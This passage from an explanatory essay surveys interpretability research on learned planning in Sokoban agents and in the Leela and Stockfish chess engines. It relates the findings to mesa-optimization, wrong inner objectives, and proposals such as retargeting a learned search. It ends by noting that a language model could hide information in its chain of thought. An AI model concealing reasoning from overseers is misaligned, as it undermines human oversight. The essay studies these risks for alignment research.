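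Their network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), consists of convolutional layers with memory. The main version has three of these layers and runs them three times before each action, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Unlike Leela's network, it also carries its internal values over from one action to the next, so it can continue a calculation it began earlier.

Guez and colleagues compared DRC with other networks, including three whose designers had built some kind of planning into their structure.

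| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a deep convolutional network) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates 15 steps with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM (has memory, but no grid layout) | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers form a search tree | 1% | 57% |
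| VIN | Layers repeat a standard planning calculation | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with a planning structure did worse than the plain convolutional network. I2A had reached about 90% in its designers' tests, so differences in training may explain part of its lower score here. The scores also don't measure look-ahead, because a planning structure that suits the game badly could lower a network's score for unrelated reasons.

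A good built-in search still helps in Sokoban. A larger DRC network solved 80% of the hardest levels by itself in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a much smaller DRC network solved 94% of them but took 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new levels, learn from little data and benefit from extra time. DRC did all three. After training on levels with four boxes, it did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven, whereas I2A's designers had reported a drop of 34%. To test the effect of time, the researchers gave trained networks up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which their actions did nothing. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the LSTM didn't improve.

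A planner would behave this way, but heuristics that spread information gradually across the grid could also improve with extra steps. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

### Reading and editing the agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a DRC agent trained on 250 million steps. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never".

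Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for every square, written $g$. A probe has 32 weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, or 160 in total, and gives that answer the score

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

A probe this small, given the network's numbers for only one square, can't work out a route by itself. It still did far better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan on the square it concerns. Leela's network stores future moves in much the same way.

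The researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. With five extra thinking steps, the routes predicted the agent's later actions better.

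Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. To push the network towards an answer at some square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the network's own numbers:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, and repeated the test with random weights of a similar size.

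| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This comes close to inserting a different future move, the experiment that Jenner's team lacked in chess. However, one of the edits directly encouraged the first step of the long route, though the agent still had to find and follow the rest. The levels were also simple, and the researchers made each set of 200 by rotating and mirroring only 25 designs.

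They also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read best also gained the most from extra thinking time. Both could simply improve with training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

### Longer plans and extra thinking time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on another DRC network, with 1.29 million parameters. They used difficult standard levels, which a greedy player can't solve, and a more precise edit:

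$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\ \alpha - p^{\top} h)$$

Here $h$ holds the network's numbers for a square and $p$ holds the probe's weights for the desired direction. The edit raises the probe's score to $\alpha$ if it was lower and otherwise changes nothing, so it doesn't disturb the network more than needed.

Edits to a box's direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended 49.3% of the time. Many of the intended pushes would have trapped the box, and the network tended not to make those. The researchers therefore also counted how often they could produce at least one alternative push that didn't obviously trap the box, and they succeeded 82.5% of the time. The same test for the agent's own path succeeded only 20.7% of the time, so the plan for the boxes seems to determine most of the behaviour.

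The box probe could predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Six extra thinking steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. When the agent needed those extra steps to solve a level but didn't get them, it put the first box on its target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

The agent also has a habit that looks wasteful. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a loop without touching any box, although every step costs reward. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the loops give the network time to finish its plan:

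- With six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared.
- The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during loops, compared with 1.37 at similar moments outside them.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

So an agent without built-in search learned to plan and to delay acting until its plan improved. But this 2024 study found no sign that the network forms several complete plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers had low confidence in this finding because they had only failed to find a stored value for each plan, and the network could have compared plans in some other way.

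### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) manually examined all 96 channels of the DRC network's hidden state, each of which holds one number for every square of the grid. They classified 59 of them as path channels, most of which record a single direction. For example, if the "right" channel for boxes is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

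To check this classification, they erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the 37 other channels, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

The weights connecting these channels show how a route grows. In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5, so the agent has to push it right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4.

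1. The network activates the "right" channel on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target.
2. One set of weights copies the activation from square 1 to square 2, and another copies it backwards from square 4 to square 3. The two halves meet, and the route is complete.
3. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there instead. The same weights carry this value back along the route to squares 2 and 1 and switch the route off, so that another can take over.

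When two routes are possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split. In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon switched off the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The Sokoban network provides better evidence of learned search than anyone has found in Leela. Cruz's chess experiments couldn't show whether one line of play affects another before the final step turns scores into probabilities. In the Sokoban network, the weights show one route suppressing another. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

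Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. They treat the activation of the path channels as a learned value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network uses it to choose between routes. They also point out that this value differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, but a longer route doesn't have a lower activation. The network tends to choose shorter routes only because they finish growing first.

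This makes it debatable whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues required a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search and isn't stored anywhere as a quantity. The preference for reaching targets comes closer to meeting the definition, though the network represents it as activation around target squares, not as a score for the whole plan.

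The Sokoban results mainly support an earlier step in the 2019 theory's argument. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an agent without built-in search would plausibly have to learn to search in a game that demands it, and this agent did. The results don't show whether it would have learned less search if it had been given a tree search.

### Stockfish leaves captures to the search

Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since August 2020, when its *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the change. The network gives each position a value but doesn't suggest moves. A traditional alpha-beta search uses the values to find the best line. This is close to the design in the 2019 paragraph, where the network supplies only a way to judge outcomes.

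The network has to be fast, because the search calls it millions of times. Its first layer adds up one list of learned numbers for each piece on the board:

$$a = b + \sum_{i} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the list for a particular piece on a particular square and $b$ is a constant. When a piece moves, most of the sum stays the same. The engine subtracts the list for the old square and adds the one for the new square, which takes far less work than starting again. A few small layers then turn the result into a value. An ordinary processor can do all of this without a graphics card.

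The developers also chose which positions the network should learn from. Suppose that material is equal, White's queen takes a rook, and Black can then take the queen. White is five points ahead on material before Black's capture and four points behind after it. The network would have to anticipate that capture to evaluate the position correctly, but it doesn't need to because Stockfish's search plays out captures before the network evaluates the position.

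The training program can therefore skip such positions. Sopel, who worked on the program, wrote in January 2022 that the developers had used an approximate test for quiet positions since they adopted this trainer. Schröder quotes the post in *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, a thread on a chess-programming forum. The test checks whether the best move is a capture or the king is in check. Schröder suggested also dropping positions in which a piece is open to capture, and guessed that 50% or 60% of the data might then be skipped.

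In another forum discussion, *NNUE* (Maughan and jdart), jdart describes the option, called "smart-fen-skipping", the same way and says its use is recommended. The README for Stockfish's trainer doesn't mention the option and refers readers to a wiki for training instructions, so it's unclear whether the developers still use it for their newest networks.

This filter is the best case for the weak reading. The search handles a certain kind of tactic, the developers remove that tactic from training, and the network loses a reason to learn it. KataGo's ladder code instead gives the network the answer as an input. Leela's training does neither, because its network has to match the tree search even in the middle of an exchange.

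The filter skips every position whose best move is a capture, so it would also remove many of the positions in which Leela's network shows look-ahead without playing the right move. Sandmann and colleagues report that 77.9% of the correct moves in their forgotten puzzles are captures.

But the filter removes only the most immediate tactics. The knight sacrifice on g6 would stay in the data, since the knight captures nothing and White isn't in check. The training values also come from searches. The sample command in Sobczyk's *Basic training procedure (train.py)* (2022) uses a data set whose name ends in "d9", for a search depth of nine. To predict these values well, a network has to anticipate some of what a depth-nine search would find, even in a quiet position.

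Nobody seems to have tested whether Stockfish's network represents future moves. If researchers found less look-ahead there than in Leela's, they couldn't attribute it to the filter alone, because a network with only a few small layers has little room for look-ahead anyway. The search requires a fast network, so it may also reduce learned look-ahead by leading developers to choose a small one, rather than by weakening the incentive to look ahead during training.

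### Why these cases don't form an experiment

The three networks differ in nearly everything that could affect look-ahead.

| | Sokoban DRC | Leela T82 | Stockfish's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in search during play | None | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta search |
| Source of training signal | Rewards from its own play | Visit shares from tree searches, and game results | Evaluations from searches |
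| Architecture | Convolutional, repeats its layers | Transformer with 15 layers | A few small layers |
| Memory between moves | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters | 1.29 million in the 2024 study | 109 million | Varies between versions |
| Output | A move and a value | Move probabilities and a value | A value |
| Evidence about look-ahead | Plans that researchers can read and edit | Future moves affect the present one in selected puzzles | None published |

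The games themselves may explain much of the difference between the Sokoban and chess results. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is a single path and doesn't need a reply to every possible opposing move. The path also fits directly onto the grid that the network uses for its internal values, and moving one square along it takes one small convolution, whereas a future chess move can depend on pieces anywhere on the board. The number of steps ahead isn't comparable either, because fifty steps in Sokoban include a lot of walking between boxes and long pushes down corridors that involve few decisions, while each of the seven moves that Cruz studied in chess could change the result.

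The DRC network also has more opportunity to search. It reuses the same weights, so it doesn't need a new copy of the search step in each layer, and it can continue its plan over several actions. The Sokoban studies therefore partly measured a longer process than Leela's network could run in a single forward pass.

However, repetition and memory aren't essential for planning. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that a ResNet represents a plan that affects its actions. This makes memory a less likely explanation for why networks plan in Sokoban at all, though it may still explain how good their plans get.

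Differences in training matter for the 2019 suggestion because tree search can both do some of the looking ahead and provide good moves for the network to learn from. The Sokoban researchers removed both when they left out the search, and the two removals could have opposite effects on how much the network looks ahead. DeepMind's chess network learned from search without using it during play, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine the network's internal values.

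The choice of test positions is another problem. Jenner and colleagues tested only hard puzzles that Leela's network solves. Guez and colleagues used a similar filter for their medium set, keeping only levels that a weaker network had failed ten times. But the Sokoban studies did not require the main network to find the solution, and the probes predicted what the agent would do, whether or not the move was right. If an effect appears in most Sokoban levels but only some chess puzzles, the difference might therefore come from how the positions were selected as much as from the networks.

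Network size is less of a concern, because the Sokoban network shows clearer planning than Leela's despite having less than one-eightieth as many parameters. But chess may use up much more of a network's capacity, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### The closest existing comparisons

No published study appears to have trained matched networks with and without tree search and compared what the networks compute internally. A few studies have done part of this.

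In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on the same version of Sokoban for 25 million steps each. MuZero had a learned model of the game and a hand-written tree search. Thinker had a learned model but no search algorithm. DRC and IMPALA had neither. IMPALA is a simpler agent that doesn't behave like a planner.

The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions. Its input was either the board and the agent's current action, or these plus some of the agent's internal computation. For MuZero, the extra information raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. The gain was similar for Thinker and moderate for DRC and IMPALA.

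MuZero has the most built-in search and the most readable plans, but this doesn't clearly contradict the weak reading, because the extra information for MuZero was the line that its tree search had visited most. The comparison doesn't show what MuZero's network would have represented without that search. For DRC, the predictor did use the network's internal values, but IMPALA's internal values also helped predictions, and Chung and colleagues point out that such values may just describe the board in a convenient form. Their DRC agent had also trained for only 25 million steps, while the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the gain from thinking time develops over the first 70 million.

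*Thinker* (2023) builds in only part of the search. It gives the agent a learned model for trying out actions, but the agent has to learn which actions to try and how to use the results, whereas MuZero's programmers wrote that procedure themselves. With less of the search built in, the agent learns more of it, as the weak reading predicts. However, the agent can't benefit from the model until it learns to use it. The result also concerns how the agent uses its model, not look-ahead within a single pass of its network.

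Other studies vary the amount of search but measure only performance. For example, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a MuZero network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with 50 simulations per move, then tested it with different numbers of simulations and with none. Throughout training, the network played better with search than without it, so it still had something to learn from search. But every test used the same network, so the experiment can't show how search affects what a network learns.

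The versions of MuZero that Hamrick and colleagues trained would be much more useful. They share a design and a set of tasks that includes Sokoban, but differ in how they use search during training. Comparing the Learn version, whose training targets come from a full search, with the One-Step version, which never uses a full search, would show the effect of training a network on search results. In the Data version, the full search only chooses moves during training, so it compensates for the network's mistakes without supplying its targets.

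If the 2019 suggestion about sharing the work is right, the Data network should have learned less look-ahead than a One-Step network of equal strength. Hamrick and colleagues compared the scores of these versions, but not their internal values. Researchers could check the prediction by applying probes and edits like those of Bush and colleagues to the network before MuZero's model takes any steps. They would need to match the networks for strength, since Data scored higher than One-Step in the original tests.

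## What follows for designs that keep the search outside the network?

A developer who wants to know what a system is planning for could write the planner by hand and use a neural network only for the judgements the planner needs. AlphaZero looks like an example of this design. Leela's design is nearly the same, but its network looks ahead by itself in at least some positions. This weakens some, but not all, of the safety argument for built-in search.

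### The case for writing the search by hand

The simplest argument for keeping the search outside the network is that people can read the algorithm. Anyone can inspect Leela's search tree to see which lines the search examined and how the numbers led to its choice. Programmers can also cap the number of simulations or exclude certain moves from the search.

Hubinger and colleagues add that programmers may be able to specify the objective of a built-in search, or train it directly. Programmers can do neither with a mesa-optimizer, because training selects networks by their outputs, and many internal objectives can lead to the same outputs. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent's reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that aims to press the button behaves the same as one that aims to light the lamp, so both earn the same reward and training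 can't select one over the other.

The paper suggests training a model to predict the reward and letting a hand-written algorithm search for actions with a high predicted reward. Training then corrects a bad prediction even if it would have led to a good action. For example, if pressing a button brings a reward ten seconds later, training penalises a model that predicts the reward at the moment of the press, although the agent would press the button either way.

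Hubinger and colleagues warn that keeping the search outside the network doesn't guarantee the right objective, because the training data doesn't determine what the model should predict for unfamiliar inputs. A model that predicts a reward ten seconds after every button press makes no mistakes in training. If the bulb later burns out and pressing the button no longer brings a reward, the model will still predict one, and the search will keep choosing the button.

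One reader of the blog version asked how hand-written search would help with a wrong objective inside the network, and the reply said only that it might prevent mesa-optimizers from arising. Another asked whether a hand-written search with a learned objective should itself count as mesa-optimization. The reply said the main benefit of writing the search by hand is access to the objective, which programmers can then train towards the goal they want or force to take a certain form. If the network learns the search too, nobody knows which of its weights represent the objective.

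That reply assumed that no mesa-optimization happens in the network *in addition to* the built-in search. The evidence from Leela shows that a network can plan ahead even when it runs inside a hand-written planner. This doesn't refute the assumption, because nobody has found an explicit objective in the network.

### What the search tree leaves out

In the knight sacrifice on g6, the network represents the rook's mate on h4 before the search has tried any moves, and this raises the probability it gives the knight move. A person reading the search tree sees that probability but not the reason for it. They miss little if the search then follows the same line to mate, because the plan appears in the tree, but a very short search leaves some of the planning behind the engine's move hidden in the network.

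The network's probabilities also decide where the search looks. Sandmann and colleagues list Leela's default settings for matches, in which an untried move starts with a value up to 0.33 below that of the current position. To estimate how long an unlikely move has to wait, suppose that one move has a probability of 90% and has received all $T$ visits so far, and that an untried move with probability $p$ starts 0.33 below it. The search tries the second move when the two scores are equal:

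$$c\,p\sqrt{T} = 0.33 + \frac{0.9\,c\sqrt{T}}{1+T}$$

Leela's $c$ starts at 1.745 and grows slowly during the search. With these numbers, a move with a probability of 5% gets its first visit after about 40 visits to the favourite, and a move with 1% after about 500. A move with 0.1% has to wait for about 14,000. (Leela makes the network's probabilities somewhat more even before it searches, and these figures refer to the adjusted ones.)

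A network can more easily cause the search to miss a good move than to choose a bad one. The search visits an overrated move early and then favors other moves once its average value falls, but it may never make the visit that would reveal an underrated move's value.

In Leela's training games, random noise and a rule that makes the search try almost every move guard against this at the root. In matches, the engine uses neither, and it stops searching early once no other move can catch up with the most visited one. So the network has more influence over the search in matches than in training games.

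### The search as a check on the network

The search often changes the network's top move. When it examines 800 positions, it finds the right move in nearly all of the puzzles where Leela's network solves the position internally but then outputs a wrong move.

The search's check on the network isn't fully independent, because the search evaluates most positions with the value head, which shares almost all of its weights with the policy head. Looking at later positions still helps, since it's easier to tell that a sacrifice worked after it has happened. But the search gets evidence from outside the network only where a line ends the game, as tactical lines in chess often do. In a task without exact rules for success, the search would have to rely entirely on learned evaluations.

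No published study appears to have shown that Leela's look-ahead serves any goal other than winning. The closest thing to a competing goal is the bias toward cautious moves in the network's last layers, but this looks like a heuristic that works in most games rather than a goal. A network can therefore steer a search in the wrong direction even when it has no goal other than the one its designers intended.

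### Direct and amortised optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge classifies systems by when they optimize, not by who wrote the algorithm. A direct optimizer works out the best action afresh in every situation $s$. An amortised optimizer learns from examples which actions suit which situations, and then applies what it has learned. In notation close to one that a commenter on the essay proposed, the two are

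$$\text{direct: } a = \arg\max_{a'} U(s, a') \qquad \text{amortised: } a = f_{\hat\phi}(s), \quad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi} \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\phi(s), a^*)\right]$$

where $U$ is the objective, $f_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$, $a^*$ is a good action from the training data, and $L$ measures the network's error. Training the network is expensive, but the cost spreads over many cheap uses, which is why Millidge calls it amortised.

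Tree search is the essay's standard example of direct optimization, and AlphaGo, in which a network guides the search, is a hybrid.

Millidge's account of the risks counts partly against built-in search. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can act arbitrarily differently from how it acted before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortised optimizer can do only what its network generalises from the training examples, so it is more likely to stay close to past behaviour. On this view, the hand-written search is the part of the engine most able to surprise its designers, even though it is the easiest part to read. Capping the number of simulations limits how far the search can depart from past behaviour, but it also makes the engine rely more on the network's own outputs.

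A critic in the comments objected that amortisation doesn't inherently make a system safe. Current networks generalise in a limited way, but almost any behaviour, including that of a system that optimises, can be described as fitting a distribution of examples.

The distinction also breaks down if amortised training produces a direct optimizer inside the network. Millidge restates the question about mesa-optimizers as whether this can happen, and tentatively doubted that a fixed-length forward pass leaves room for powerful ones. Another commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. The chess results give both some support, since Leela's network looks ahead in a single pass, but only by a few moves.

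### Redirecting a search

If a network has learned to search, developers might be able to redirect that search instead of preventing it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would first find the network's internal representation of the goal they want, such as carrying out the user's intentions. Then they would find the part of the network that searches and rewire it to aim at that representation.

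The plan assumes that networks form concepts similar to human ones and learn a general search that can work towards different goals. Wentworth argues that the plan would eliminate the problem of a wrong inner objective. It would leave the problem of choosing the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Programmers can replace the quantity that a built-in search maximises without looking inside a network, but this may not be enough to give them the same control. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal imagines giving Stockfish a new goal, to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search algorithm could use this goal, but the heuristics that make it fast are designed for winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

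An engine like AlphaZero would have the same problem. A programmer could replace the value head with a function that counts pawns, but the policy head would still suggest moves that win games. If it gave a move that saves a pawn a probability of 0.1%, the search might need thousands of simulations before trying that move.

A critic of the proposal argued more generally that no realistic system can compare every possible plan. Even if it compares a million, most of the selection happens when it generates them. The critic discussed A*, a path-finding algorithm that saves time by estimating the remaining distance on each route. If the goal changes, the estimate has to change too, and the critic didn't see how to do that for a powerful system.

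Wentworth answered that a system could produce such estimates automatically by ignoring some constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a usable estimate for any start and destination. Many heuristics would then depend on the environment, not the goal. The critic accepted that a network could work this way, but expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they trained on.

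In Leela's network, the attention heads that follow how a rook or a knight moves would probably be useful for any goal on a chessboard. The final move probabilities and evaluations are about winning, and the built-in search uses only those parts of the network.

Another commenter thought that finding a learned search would be worthwhile even if nobody could redirect it, because developers could identify its target, change the training, and check the new target before deploying the system.

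### Planning with an explicit objective

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an architecture centered on built-in planning. A learned world model predicts what a sequence of actions would lead to, a cost module scores the predicted outcome, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. Designers hard-wire one part of the cost module, so training can't change it, while another part learns to predict future costs.

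The proposal shares the strength of the 2019 design, since people can inspect and set the hard-wired costs. It also shares the limitation that the world model and the learned costs can be wrong in situations unlike the training data. Because planning is slow, LeCun includes a policy network that learns to imitate the planner's choices and can then act without it. The explicit objective would govern the planner, but the policy network, like AlphaZero's policy head, might learn to plan too.

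### Which designs reward look-ahead?

Developers can't decide directly whether a network looks ahead, but they can change how much it gains from doing so.

| Design | Does training reward the network for looking ahead? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Train a policy on search results | Yes, because the loss measures the policy before the search can correct it | Look-ahead in Leela's network |
| Train only an evaluator and let the search resolve tactics first | Less, for the tactics that the search resolves | No known study of what such a network computes |
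| Limit the number of layers or the memory | Yes, but the network has less room for it | Leela's network needs no memory to look ahead; Sokoban networks plan with memory and, to some extent, without it |
| Give the network search results as input | Less, for whatever the results cover | No known test, though KataGo uses this design for ladders |

Training only an evaluator comes closest to the 2019 proposal. It removes the policy head, so learned move probabilities no longer steer the search. The network is still under some pressure to learn to look ahead, because its training values usually depend on search. In chess, this design doesn't have to weaken play, since Stockfish's network only evaluates positions. It may not suit other tasks. Millidge notes that direct optimization has more trouble when there are very many possible actions, when chance plays a large role, or when the system can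 see only part of the situation. Without learned suggestions, a search in such a task might never find a good plan.

A strong search also makes the evaluator's errors matter more, because it looks for the positions the evaluator rates highest, including those it overrates. A commenter on Millidge's essay compares two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers can generate many answers and keep the best one (direct optimization), or train the language model to produce high-scoring answers (amortised optimization). Research on excessive optimization found that the effect of optimizing more differs between the two methods. Moving the search out of the network therefore changes how errors in the objective do harm, but it doesn't remove those errors.

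Limits on time or memory have a similar drawback. Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on slow networks to discourage mesa-optimizers and memory to encourage them, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. They also offered the "speculative conjecture" that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer.

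"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a time penalty discourages mesa-optimizers but, if one arises anyway, can favour one that pursues a simple substitute for the intended objective. The paper compares this with human evolution. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain needs no such calculation. Similarly, a chess network that can look only two or three moves ahead might compare lines by the material they win, because it can't follow them to the end of the game.

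Giving a network search results as inputs removes the pressure to learn to look ahead most directly when the search answers a narrow question, as it does for ladders in KataGo. This approach is less promising for a broad question, such as which move is best. A network given a short search's answer to that question can improve on it only by noticing what the search missed, and one way to do that is to look further ahead.

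### The comparison with reasoning models

The reasoning models that Sandmann and colleagues compare with Leela learn from their own successful chains of thought, much as a policy can be trained on search results. The analogy fails when the model seldom finds a solution. If it writes a correct chain once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 will contain none about 98% of the time, and training then has no success to reinforce. The analogy also fails after training, because Leela's search corrects many of the network's mistakes during a match, but when a language model runs without a search, a mistake in its last layers goes straight into the output. The language model also has no hand-written planner for people to inspect, because it explores in text itself. People can read that text, but it isn't a record kept by separate code, as Leela's search tree is, and Millidge points out that a model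 could hide information in its own output for later steps to use.
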